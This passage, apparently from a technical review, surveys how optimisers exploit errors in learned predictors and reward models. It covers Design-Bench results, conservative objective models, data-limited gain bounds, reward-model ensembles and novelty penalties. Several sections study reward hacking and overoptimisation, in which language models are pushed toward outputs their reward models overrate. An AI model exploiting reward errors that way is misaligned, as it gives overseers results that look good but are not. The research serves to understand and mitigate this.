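Gradient ascent beat CMA-ES on five problems and REINFORCE on seven. Those two methods use only the model's scores, which clearly didn't protect them from the model's errors. Starting from good designs did not always protect gradient ascent either. On the Ant problem, its best result was about half as good as the best design in the training data. It reached 0.944 with 50 steps on a conservative objective model, a predictor trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar designs.

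CMA-ES did best on the Ant problem, but its results varied widely. The standard deviation across runs was 0.732, and the median design had a value of −0.045, worse than anything in the full dataset. The benchmark's main measure is the best of 128 designs, so a method can score well with one good design even if the rest are poor. That is useful to someone who can measure all 128, but someone who can't make new measurements has no way of telling which design is the good one, so the median is a better guide to what they would get.

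On the task of designing a fluorescent protein 237 amino acids long, gradient ascent scored 0.864, REINFORCE 0.865 and CMA-ES 0.054. Trabucco and colleagues left this task out of the final benchmark because most methods performed almost identically.

Hoang and colleagues later ran six of the benchmark's problems again, starting every method from the same 128 designs:

| Problem | Gradient ascent: best / median | CMA-ES: best / median | MATCH-OPT: best / median |
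|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | 0.271 / 0.130 | 0.974 / −0.049 | 0.931 / 0.611 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.895 / 0.742 | 0.722 / 0.482 | 0.957 / 0.887 |
| Hopper robot controller | 0.780 / 0.089 | 0.620 / −0.033 | 1.572 / 0.393 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 / 0.641 | 0.757 / 0.590 | 0.732 / 0.439 |
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.954 / 0.510 | 0.978 / 0.592 | 0.977 / 0.594 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.966 / 0.794 | 0.966 / 0.786 | 0.924 / 0.720 |

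The best design from CMA-ES beat the best from gradient ascent on three of the six problems and tied on one, but gradient ascent had the better median on five. This somewhat supports local search when nobody can check the results. MATCH-OPT had a better median than gradient ascent on four problems, with the largest gain on Ant, where gradient ascent had done very badly. Its median was lower on the other two, so better slope training doesn't reliably improve results.

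Neither comparison isolates the effect of the search method. The optimisers in *Design-Bench* did not all use the same predictor, since REINFORCE used a group of models that had passed an accuracy check. Neither study compared designs with equal predicted scores. For superconductors and drug molecules, the score treated as the true value came from another learned model, which could have its own errors. CMA-ES also searches less broadly than uniform random search.

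### Step size and number of steps

The number and size of the steps limit how far a climb can go. If the slope of U never exceeds L, then m steps of size η move the design at most mηL from its starting point. Fifty steps of size 0.1 and 500 steps of size 0.01 therefore have the same limit. The distance also depends on the units of the inputs, so Trabucco and colleagues rescaled each input to have the same spread. Without rescaling of the inputs and values, gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse on the Hopper problem.

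Hoang and colleagues proved a bound on the harm from wrong slopes. They compared the true value at the end of a climb on U with the true value at the end of a climb on V, using the same starting point, step size and number of steps. The two differ by at most

mηℓ(1 + ημ)^(m−1) × (greatest slope of W)

where ℓ is the greatest slope of V and μ limits how quickly that slope can change. The factor (1 + ημ)^(m−1) allows for errors that compound. Once the two climbs have separated, they follow slopes at different places and can move still further apart.

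With ℓ = μ = 1 and a greatest error slope of 0.1, the bound is about 0.26 for 50 steps of size 0.02, and about 53 for 50 steps of size 0.1. Hoang and colleagues note that the bound stops growing with the number of steps if η is at most 1/m, but this condition keeps mη at or below 1, so extra steps only divide the same limited distance more finely. With very small steps the bound approaches zero, but so does any improvement over the starting design. A designer can't use the bound to decide where to stop, because it depends on the greatest slope of W anywhere in the space, including places without data.

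The best stopping point depends on the true value beyond the data. In the one-dimensional example, a climb from 0.5 in steps of 0.1 should stop after 5 steps, at x = 1. If the true value instead kept rising until x = 5 and then fell, the climb should take 45 steps, but the measurements between 0 and 1, the predictor and every test on held-out data would be the same. Any stopping rule that uses only this information therefore gives the same number of steps in both cases. One new measurement at x = 2 would distinguish the cases, because the true value there is 0 in the first and 2 in the second.

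The same problem affects the step size. A designer can check that each step raises U and reduce η if it doesn't, but this check doesn't measure V. Trabucco and colleagues used a fixed number of steps on every problem and left the search for a better rule to future work.

In *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on the data to choose a separate step size for each input, using a reinforcement learning method that avoids choices unlike those in the data. The best Ant design scored 0.949, compared with the 0.293 that Trabucco and colleagues had reported for ordinary gradient ascent. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the best design scored only 0.303, so flexible step sizes alone were not enough.

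The gain may have little to do with the predictor's slope. To create training examples, the researchers took pairs of good known designs and calculated the step sizes that lead exactly from one to the other. The policy therefore learns to move among good known designs, regardless of which direction the predictor's slope points.

Chemingui and colleagues also choose some of their method's settings without new measurements. They estimate the value of each proposed design by averaging the known values of its nearest neighbours in the data, and keep the settings whose designs have the best estimates. This can reveal that a search has ended among poor designs. But an average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the estimate can't show whether a proposed design is better than every design in the data.

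## The case that the fixed dataset sets the limit

No search method adds measurements to a fixed dataset. This suggests a third view, that the choice of optimiser is secondary because a search can gain only from the information about V in the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias formalised this view as a theorem and tested it on language models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

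### The bound and its proof

Their model has a large pool of possible responses. The true value of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p, and the optimiser must give a relevant one. Someone picks M pairs of responses without knowing their values or the prompt, and a judge records which response in each pair is better. The reference policy also knows nothing about the values, so the average true value of its responses is μ. The optimised policy sees the comparisons and the prompt, and may move an average of K nats from the reference policy. Its gain Δ is its average true value minus μ, and the theorem is

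Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

So the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) sets the ceiling.

The proof for K rests on a general inequality. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[e^f]

This holds because KL divergence is never negative: applying that fact to P and the distribution proportional to Q·e^f, then rearranging, gives the inequality. Let Q describe the reference policy's choice, P the optimised policy's choice, and f = t(V − μ) for some positive number t. The reference policy chooses without regard to value, so under Q the difference V − μ is normal with mean zero, and the last term equals t²σ²/2. Hence tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

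Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2) and their sum is σ√(2K).

For the data, the argument starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. A response outside the comparisons has an expected value of μ whatever the judge said, so choosing it gains nothing on average. At best, the optimiser would know the exact value of every compared response and choose the best relevant one, or an uncompared one if they were all below average. Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(V − μ)) over the compared responses that are relevant. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and each adds e^(t²σ²/2) on average, so

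E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2)

Jensen's inequality gives e^(tE[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Neither argument mentions a predictor or a search method. Within the model, the ceiling applies to gradient ascent as much as to best-of-n.

### How far the ceiling is from what optimisers reach

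Suppose p = 0.01 and K is large enough not to set the limit. With 100,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6 and the ceiling is about 3.9σ. With a million comparisons the ceiling is about 4.5σ, and raising it to 5σ would take about 13 million. Reaching the higher ceilings also takes more optimisation. Best-of-n reaches 7.6 nats at about 5,400 samples and 9.9 nats, the corresponding value for a million comparisons, at about 54,000. If K were only 5, the ceiling would be about 3.2σ with either dataset.

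Even a policy that always chose the worst relevant response would stay below the ceiling, so the ceiling alone doesn't show that the optimiser is unimportant. Aouad and colleagues therefore construct a dataset, a reference policy and a predictor that come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when K and p√M are very large. The dataset compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking if the judge makes no mistakes.

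The gap is much wider at ordinary sizes. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the group has 447 responses, of which four or five are relevant to a typical prompt. The best of these is only about 1.0σ above average, while the ceiling is 3.9σ. Other datasets of the same size might do better, but the theorem still allows the predictor and the optimiser to make a large difference.

### The experiment with 300,000 comparisons

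The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, which made true value easy to measure. The researchers drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a small language model, paired them, and had the large model pick the better response in each pair. They trained predictors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Then they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gain in true value at any n.

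They also tried exponential reweighting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a probability proportional to e^(βU), where β sets the strength of optimisation. This is the ideal solution when training rewards a high score and penalises KL divergence. In some runs they added noise to the judge's choices, which changed about a third of them. For each setting they fitted the peak gains to a + b·f(M) with several choices of f. R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, came out as follows:

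| Predictor | Judge | Optimiser | f = √log M | f = log M | f = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.502 |
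| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out gains proportional to M, but they are much weaker evidence that gains follow √log M rather than log M. For the smallest predictor, log M fits about as well as √log M, and slightly better with a noisy judge. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger predictors with an exact judge. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, if they are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They differ more beyond that range, where another thousandfold increase in data would add 85% of the rise so far if gains follow √log M, and 111% if they follow log M. Either way, more data of the same kind would bring slow progress.

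It's less clear what the extra data supplied. The larger datasets added prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain may have come from the variety of prompts, not the number of comparisons. The test responses were also new. In the theoretical model, a response that hasn't been compared has an expected value of μ, so choosing among the test responses would have gained nothing. The gains came from generalisation, as the predictors learnt what good answers look like on some prompts and applied it to others. The theoretical model represents this only crudely, through p.

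The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the optimiser matters. Best-of-n and reweighting gave similar fits, but both choose among the same samples from the reference policy. The experiment didn't test methods that can go beyond those samples, such as gradient ascent or reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human judges to future work. They also chose the best n using the true value, which a designer with only the predictor wouldn't know.

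### Why the theory has a ceiling but no fall

The proof that the ceiling is nearly reachable uses an ideal predictor, which gives each response its expected true value given the comparisons. Such a predictor is calibrated, and for any policy that sees only the comparisons and the prompt,

E[V(chosen response)] = E[U(chosen response)]

In the theory, the average error of the chosen responses is zero, so a policy with a higher average score also has a higher average true value, and overoptimisation can't happen. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* advises setting K near log(pM) because a larger budget risks overoptimisation, but in the theory a larger budget is at worst useless. The decline that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summaries, and that Gao and colleagues measured, must come from something the theory leaves out.

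Part of the answer is the assumption that a response outside the data is, on average, as good as one from the reference policy. Random designs in *Design-Bench* were generally worse than the best known ones, and random strings of letters are worse than a language model's answers. If an optimiser can move away from the reference policy, picking an unknown output can therefore produce a much worse result.

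Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a case where the fixed dataset sets the limit. Their agent understands its environment perfectly and takes the course of action with the highest predicted score, which depends only on the outcome. They compare an agent that acts at random with a highly capable agent that pursues a random objective. The first is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second could rearrange the world to suit its objective, which is much worse. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold v, set between the values of the outcomes these two agents produce.

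Their main theorem says that, to keep the agent's expected value at or above v, the predictor must contain at least

(1/a) · [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about V. Here b is slightly above the average value from pursuing a random objective, and a is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the predictor needs at least 2.3 million bits. A judge's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons.

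The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable. If the outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will be reachable, the agent will take the top-scoring outcome in that group. The predictor must therefore put a good outcome at the top of many of the groups.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information required is prohibitive. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of these descriptions. These estimates depend heavily on b. Lowering b from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bracket only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits. To reach terabytes, b would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point, and no one knows how to measure b for a real system.

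The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one software change causes a blackout gives no information about a nearly identical change. An extension lets similar outcomes share a value, but still allows no generalisation between groups of similar outcomes. Reward models generalise more than that, as the experiment with new prompts showed. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that data requirements can become enormous than that they do in practice.

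The dataset alone doesn't set the limit, because with the same dataset, full optimisation can be catastrophic while mild optimisation is useful. The same work proves that, for any positive amount of information, some predictor combined with some limited strength of optimisation does better than acting without information. Optimisation is limited by a penalty on KL divergence from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, and the result requires some of those policies to be better than others in the actual environment. The result doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be for a given predictor.

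### Low test error and large regret

The usual measure of the harm is regret, the true value lost by optimising U instead of V. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) states in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A small example shows that low error on held-out data doesn't guarantee it either, so a designer can't rely on such a test to judge whether the data are good enough.

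Suppose the reference policy's outputs have true values between 0 and 1, and the predictor scores all but one in 10,000 of them exactly right. The rare exceptions have a true value of 0, but the predictor gives them a score of 10. Its mean absolute error is only 0.001, and it ranks about 99.98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-10 sampling is nearly safe because its samples include a rare output only about 0.1% of the time. With best-of-10,000, the samples include at least one 63% of the time, and a rare output is then always selected. A policy trained to produce only these outputs has a true value of 0, even though its KL divergence from the reference policy is just 9.2 nats.

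For best-of-n, low test error does give some protection. Best-of-n selects any particular output with at most n times the probability that a single draw produces it. If the average absolute error on the reference policy's outputs is ε, the average absolute error on the selected output is therefore at most nε. The same limit applies to the output that V would have selected from the same draws, so regret is at most 2nε. In the example, this bound is 0.02 for n = 10, but 20 for n = 10,000, which is too large to give any protection. The guarantee also requires test data from the reference policy, and it doesn't cover a search that goes outside that policy's outputs, whatever the value of n.

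More data help only if they cover the right outputs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with many comparisons of action 1 with action 2 and a single comparison of action 2 with action 3. The best choice is action 4, which no comparison includes. The single noisy comparison leads the fitted model to prefer action 1 or 2 often enough that average regret stays above 0.1, however many times judges compare actions 1 and 2.

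Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret in practice. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. They optimised an 8-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the gain in true reward as a share of the gain from optimising the true reward directly with the same settings.

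Accuracy on a standard set of test comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Accuracy is therefore informative, but predictors with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. If V and W were independent and normally distributed, accuracy would determine the outcome, because it would fix the ratio of the variances in Gao and colleagues' formula. An accuracy of 75% would mean equal variances. Wen and colleagues found cases far from this pattern. With one model as the standard, true value hardly fell as n increased, but with another it fell for nearly every predictor.

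The most useful test comparisons also depended on the optimiser. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when it was measured on pairs of middling and poor responses, and the outcome of PPO, which optimised harder, when it was measured on pairs of good and middling responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some are harmless or even helpful in policy-gradient training. Measures that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

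### Which predictions have to be right

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three theoretical results that support even more strongly the view that the dataset sets the limit. In each, a predictor can learn nearly all of the function's values well from a reasonable number of samples, and an optimiser that can query the true function finds a good solution quickly, but no algorithm can reliably find a good solution from the samples alone. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum.

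A panel of 100 switches, one of them secret, illustrates the limit in simplified form. When exactly one switch is on, the value is 1 if it is the secret switch and 0 if it is not. Every other setting has a value of 0.5. Someone who can test settings finds the secret switch in at most 100 tries. But a million random settings will almost certainly include none with exactly one switch on, so they give no information about which switch is secret. A predictor that always answers 0.5 passes every test on random settings, and no optimiser can make up for the missing information. Better-chosen samples would solve the problem in this example, but the three theorems are stronger because they hold whatever distribution the samples come from.

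According to Qian and colleagues, it is enough for the predictor to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits while running on it, so the requirement depends on the optimiser. Methods that compare scores need accurate values at those points, and gradient descent needs accurate slopes.

In the convex case, let D be the greatest distance between two points in the search space, G the greatest slope of the true function, and ζ the greatest error in the slope along the optimiser's path. After T steps of a suitable size, the average of the points visited is within

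(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum. With D = G = 1, ζ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.11. More steps shrink the first term but not the second, so the shortfall can stay near 0.1. Unlike the bound of Hoang and colleagues, this one doesn't depend on slope errors in places that the search never reaches. It does require the true function to be convex, which rules out misleading local minima.

Small errors can matter a lot in the other cases. One theorem covers a greedy search that builds a set by repeatedly adding the item with the highest predicted benefit, where each item adds less as the set grows. With ten items and exact values, the search achieves at least 65% of the best possible value. If the values along its path may be off by 1%, the guarantee falls to 59%, and at 10% it falls to 30%.

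These results limit the claim that the dataset matters more than the optimiser. A predictor may be accurate along one method's search path and badly wrong along another's, even though its training data is the same. A designer can't check the condition without new measurements. Qian and colleagues' method trains on artificial search paths built from the existing data. It had the best average rank of 25 methods on five *Design-Bench* tasks, but they describe the theory as motivation for the method, not as proof that it works.

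## The case for correcting the predictor

Overestimates harm a search more than underestimates do, because the search may select a bad design that the predictor overrates, whereas underrating a good design makes the search miss it and select another. Some researchers therefore try to remove the overestimates, even if this creates more underestimates, so that developers can then search as hard as they like.

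Suppose U(x) ≤ V(x) for every design x, and a search that starts from the best known design x₀ returns a design x* with at least as high a score. Then

V(x*) ≥ U(x*) ≥ U(x₀)

If the predictor is also accurate at x₀, the result is at least as good as the best known design, whichever search method is used. Further search can only raise U(x*), and the guaranteed value rises with it. Researchers call this approach pessimism. A predictor that gives a very low score to everything outside the data also meets the condition, but optimising against it never produces a new design. It is hard to lower the overestimates without also lowering the scores of good new designs.

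### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, lowered the scores of designs that input-gradient ascent would find. Their method resembles adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on the inputs that fool it:

1. Take designs from the data and run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each on the current predictor.
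2. Adjust the predictor to fit the measured values, while lowering its scores at the end points of the climbs and raising them on the data.
3. Repeat with the adjusted predictor, whose climbs may now end elsewhere.
4. After training, start from the best measured design and run 50 steps on the finished predictor.

The predictor minimises

½ E_data[(U(x) − y)²] + α (E_ends[U(x)] − E_data[U(x)])

where y is the measured value and α sets the strength of the correction. Without the last term, training could push down the scores of familiar designs too.

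The effect is clearest for an idealised predictor that can take any value at each design. Let D(x) be the share of the data at x, and μ(x) the share of climbs that end there. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

U(x) = V(x) − α (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

With α = 0.1, a design that makes up 5% of the end points scores 0.4 below its true value if it makes up 1% of the data, and 0.05 above it if it makes up 10% of the data. The average error over the end points is never positive, because μ/D averages at least 1 there.

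Where there are no data, nothing in this formula stops the score from falling indefinitely. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α during training, so that it grows only while the average score of the end points exceeds that of the data by more than a set margin, τ. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that for real neural networks a large enough α keeps the average score of the end points at or below the average true value of those points.

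They tested the method on seven design problems from *Design-Bench* and took the best of 128 proposed designs. The normalised average was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the mean of several predictors. The median designs give a less flattering picture. These are the medians for six of the problems:

| Problem | Best in training data | Ordinary predictor | Mean of several predictors | Conservative model |
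|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Hopper robot controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.386 |
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.497 |
| DNA sequence, 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.608 |

On the robot problems, ordinary gradient ascent did very badly, and the correction prevented much of the damage. On superconductors and the short DNA sequences, ordinary gradient ascent already improved on the data, and the correction lost some or all of that improvement. On the first four problems in the table, the median conservative design was worse than the best known design or about equal to it, so someone who couldn't measure the proposals would have gained almost nothing by using one.

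The conservative model was also less sensitive to the number of steps. With an ordinary predictor, the true value rose briefly, then fell, whereas with the conservative model it stayed high. Trabucco and colleagues also report that larger values of τ made the climbs more stable, which fits the explanation poorly because a larger τ means a weaker correction in their formula.

### Searches that training did not cover

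The correction applies most directly to the designs where the training climbs ended, so the final search uses the same number of steps. Even then, the proof gives only the average error over starting points. If one climb in 100 ends at a design that the predictor overrates by 5, and the other 99 end at designs that it underrates by 0.15, the predictor underrates the designs by about 0.1 on average. The final search starts from one design, the best in the data, and may be the climb that ends at an overrated design.

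The proof doesn't cover runs longer than 50 steps. Because τ lets the end points score somewhat higher than the data, the predicted score may still be rising away from the data after 50 steps. More steps would then move the design into regions that training never penalised. The experiments suggest that this often does little harm on the benchmark problems, but they don't rule out harm on other problems.

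Training that makes gradient ascent safe can still leave errors that a broad search finds. In the one-dimensional example, 50 steps of 0.1 from data between 0 and 1 end between 5 and 6. Suppose training lowers the scores beyond 1 until climbs from the data stop near the true optimum, but leaves the false peak at 8 unchanged. Gradient ascent from the data is now safe for any number of steps, because it can't cross the dip before the false peak. But a broad search with 300 random draws would still usually end on that peak.

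During training, a developer could instead penalise the designs that a broad search finds. That would work in one dimension, where a few hundred draws are enough to find the peak. In a large space, each round of training might remove some false peaks and leave many others for a later, longer search to find. Trabucco and colleagues tested their conservative predictor only with input-gradient ascent, not with the evolutionary and policy-gradient methods in their comparison.

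### Making the predictor less sensitive to its parameters

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, made a similar criticism, that conservative objective models cover only a local part of the space beyond the data. Their own method, IGNITE, doesn't try to identify risky designs. It penalises a predictor whose average output would change a lot after a small change in its parameters. If ω stands for the parameters and ρ for the size of the change, the largest effect is roughly

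ρ · ‖∇ω E_data[U(x)]‖

The penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the parameters, whereas input-gradient ascent follows the gradient with respect to the design, so the penalty doesn't directly reduce the gradient that the search follows. The rationale for the penalty assumes that some small change in the parameters would turn the predictor into the true function. If no change of that size alters the predictions much, they must already be close to the truth.

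Both parts of this reasoning are open to doubt. The true function may be far from the predictor, and the penalty applies to the average prediction, so large opposite changes at two designs can cancel. Dao and colleagues prove that low sensitivity on the data implies low sensitivity elsewhere, but their bound includes a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to data points. With a million parameters and 25,000 designs, that square root contributes a factor of about 6, even though the theory assumes outputs between 0 and 1.

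Dao and colleagues tested the penalty with more kinds of search than the experiments on conservative models covered. They added it to 11 optimisers on four *Design-Bench* problems, and the best design improved in 35 of the 44 cases. These improvements averaged about 0.019 and were often smaller than the variation between runs. The largest was 0.096, for the policy-gradient method REINFORCE on the D'Kitty problem. For the evolutionary method CMA-ES, no result changed by more than 0.005.

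The penalty also couldn't replace conservative training. On the Ant problem, it raised the result of ordinary gradient ascent from 0.303 to 0.320, while a conservative objective model without the penalty reached 0.897. Adding the penalty to conservative models changed their results only slightly, from −0.007 to +0.004. Dao and colleagues chose the strength of the constraint partly by comparing true values on the test problems, which a designer with only fixed data could not do.

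### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, the most common correction trains several reward models and uses their disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores U₁, …, U_k:

- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance penalty: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

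Suppose five reward models give a bad answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The mean selects the bad answer, 3 to 2.5, because of a single high score. The worst case selects the other answer, 2.5 to 2. So does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, because the bad answer's variance is 4, which lowers its mean score from 3 to a penalised score of 1. But if all five models had given the bad answer 7, all three rules would have selected it.

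Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true values. Each of their ensembles had five members, which started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same comparisons. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

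They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, and saw no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or its mean score minus a variance penalty. The mean alone also avoided overoptimisation with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final true value by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

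Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning with PPO. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its members reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the members grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training on the mean score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently moved the generator towards answers that some members scored too highly.

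Ensembles also improve the designs found by input-gradient ascent. In Trabucco and colleagues' experiments, following the lowest score in an ensemble raised the best Ant design from 0.293 to 0.479, and following the mean raised it to 0.445. Both were still below the best design in the data.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task, which were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution.

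The reward models disagreed more once the researchers optimised against one of them. When one model chose the best of n answers, models that shared its pretraining rated that answer higher than models with different pretraining did. Two models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 samples more than half the time. Their rankings of the generator's outputs also became less similar during reinforcement learning.

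Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one member might score every answer to a prompt much lower than the others do. When the scores were combined, the lowest would then always come from that member. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, so that members had comparable scales.

Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. The tests used best-of-n with up to 32 or 64 samples, depending on the task, and PPO with various KL penalties. Neither kind of ensemble stopped the optimiser from exploiting errors that all its members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward models scored factual accuracy and too long when they scored quality, and a chatbot overused formulaic answer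 formats.

Coste and colleagues may have got more favourable results partly because of their labels. Their gold model produced all the comparisons, and the mistakes they added were random, so the data contained no systematic human bias for all the ensemble members to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their summary-quality and chatbot reward models on human judgements, which can contain such biases.

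Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of J members has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of the mean score has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of members can bring it below 0.5σ². The average disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores, is

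σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

At ρ = 0.9, five members have an average disagreement of only 0.08σ², but their mean has an error variance of 0.92σ². They agree closely because they make the same mistakes. Detecting these mistakes takes outside information about true value, such as new human ratings, because an answer that every member overrates by 2 points gets the same scores as an answer that is 2 points better.

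Afrin and Shihab also bound how much best-of-n overrates the sample it selects. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the selected sample is overrated on average by at most √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, this limit is about 3.7σ for one reward model and 2.9σ for five, and it stays above about 2.6σ however many are added. The bound extends to a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates only if the errors of those candidates stay within the same limits, given all earlier candidates and scores. A search that learns where the reward models overrate answers breaks this condition.

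Ensembles remain the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Much later work has tried to make them use fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one language model and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added parameters called LoRA adapters. One comparison found the adapters more effective. In both designs, the members share their pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be a source of shared errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten final layers on one shared model and the same data, and still found substantial differences in their scores. These differences show that individual reward models are unreliable, but give no estimate of the errors all ten share.

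Making the generator conservative doesn't solve the problem either. *Pessimism's Paradox*, which used an ensemble of three reward models, reports that training the generator more conservatively at first made it exploit reward errors more in later online training.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add one small network to an existing reward model, which takes less computation than an ensemble. Their method, caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations where a network predicts badly, because those situations are probably new. Caution instead lowers a response's score when the network predicts badly, since that suggests the response is new.

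The small network P learns to predict the numbers T that an inner layer of the frozen reward model computes for a response. Its training examples are ordinary samples from the reference policy and need no human labels. P should therefore predict well on typical responses and badly on unusual ones. The corrected score is

U(y) − λ ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

Yu and colleagues tested it with best-of-n, using up to 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained P only on responses to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They then measured the percentage of correct answers on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512:

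| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

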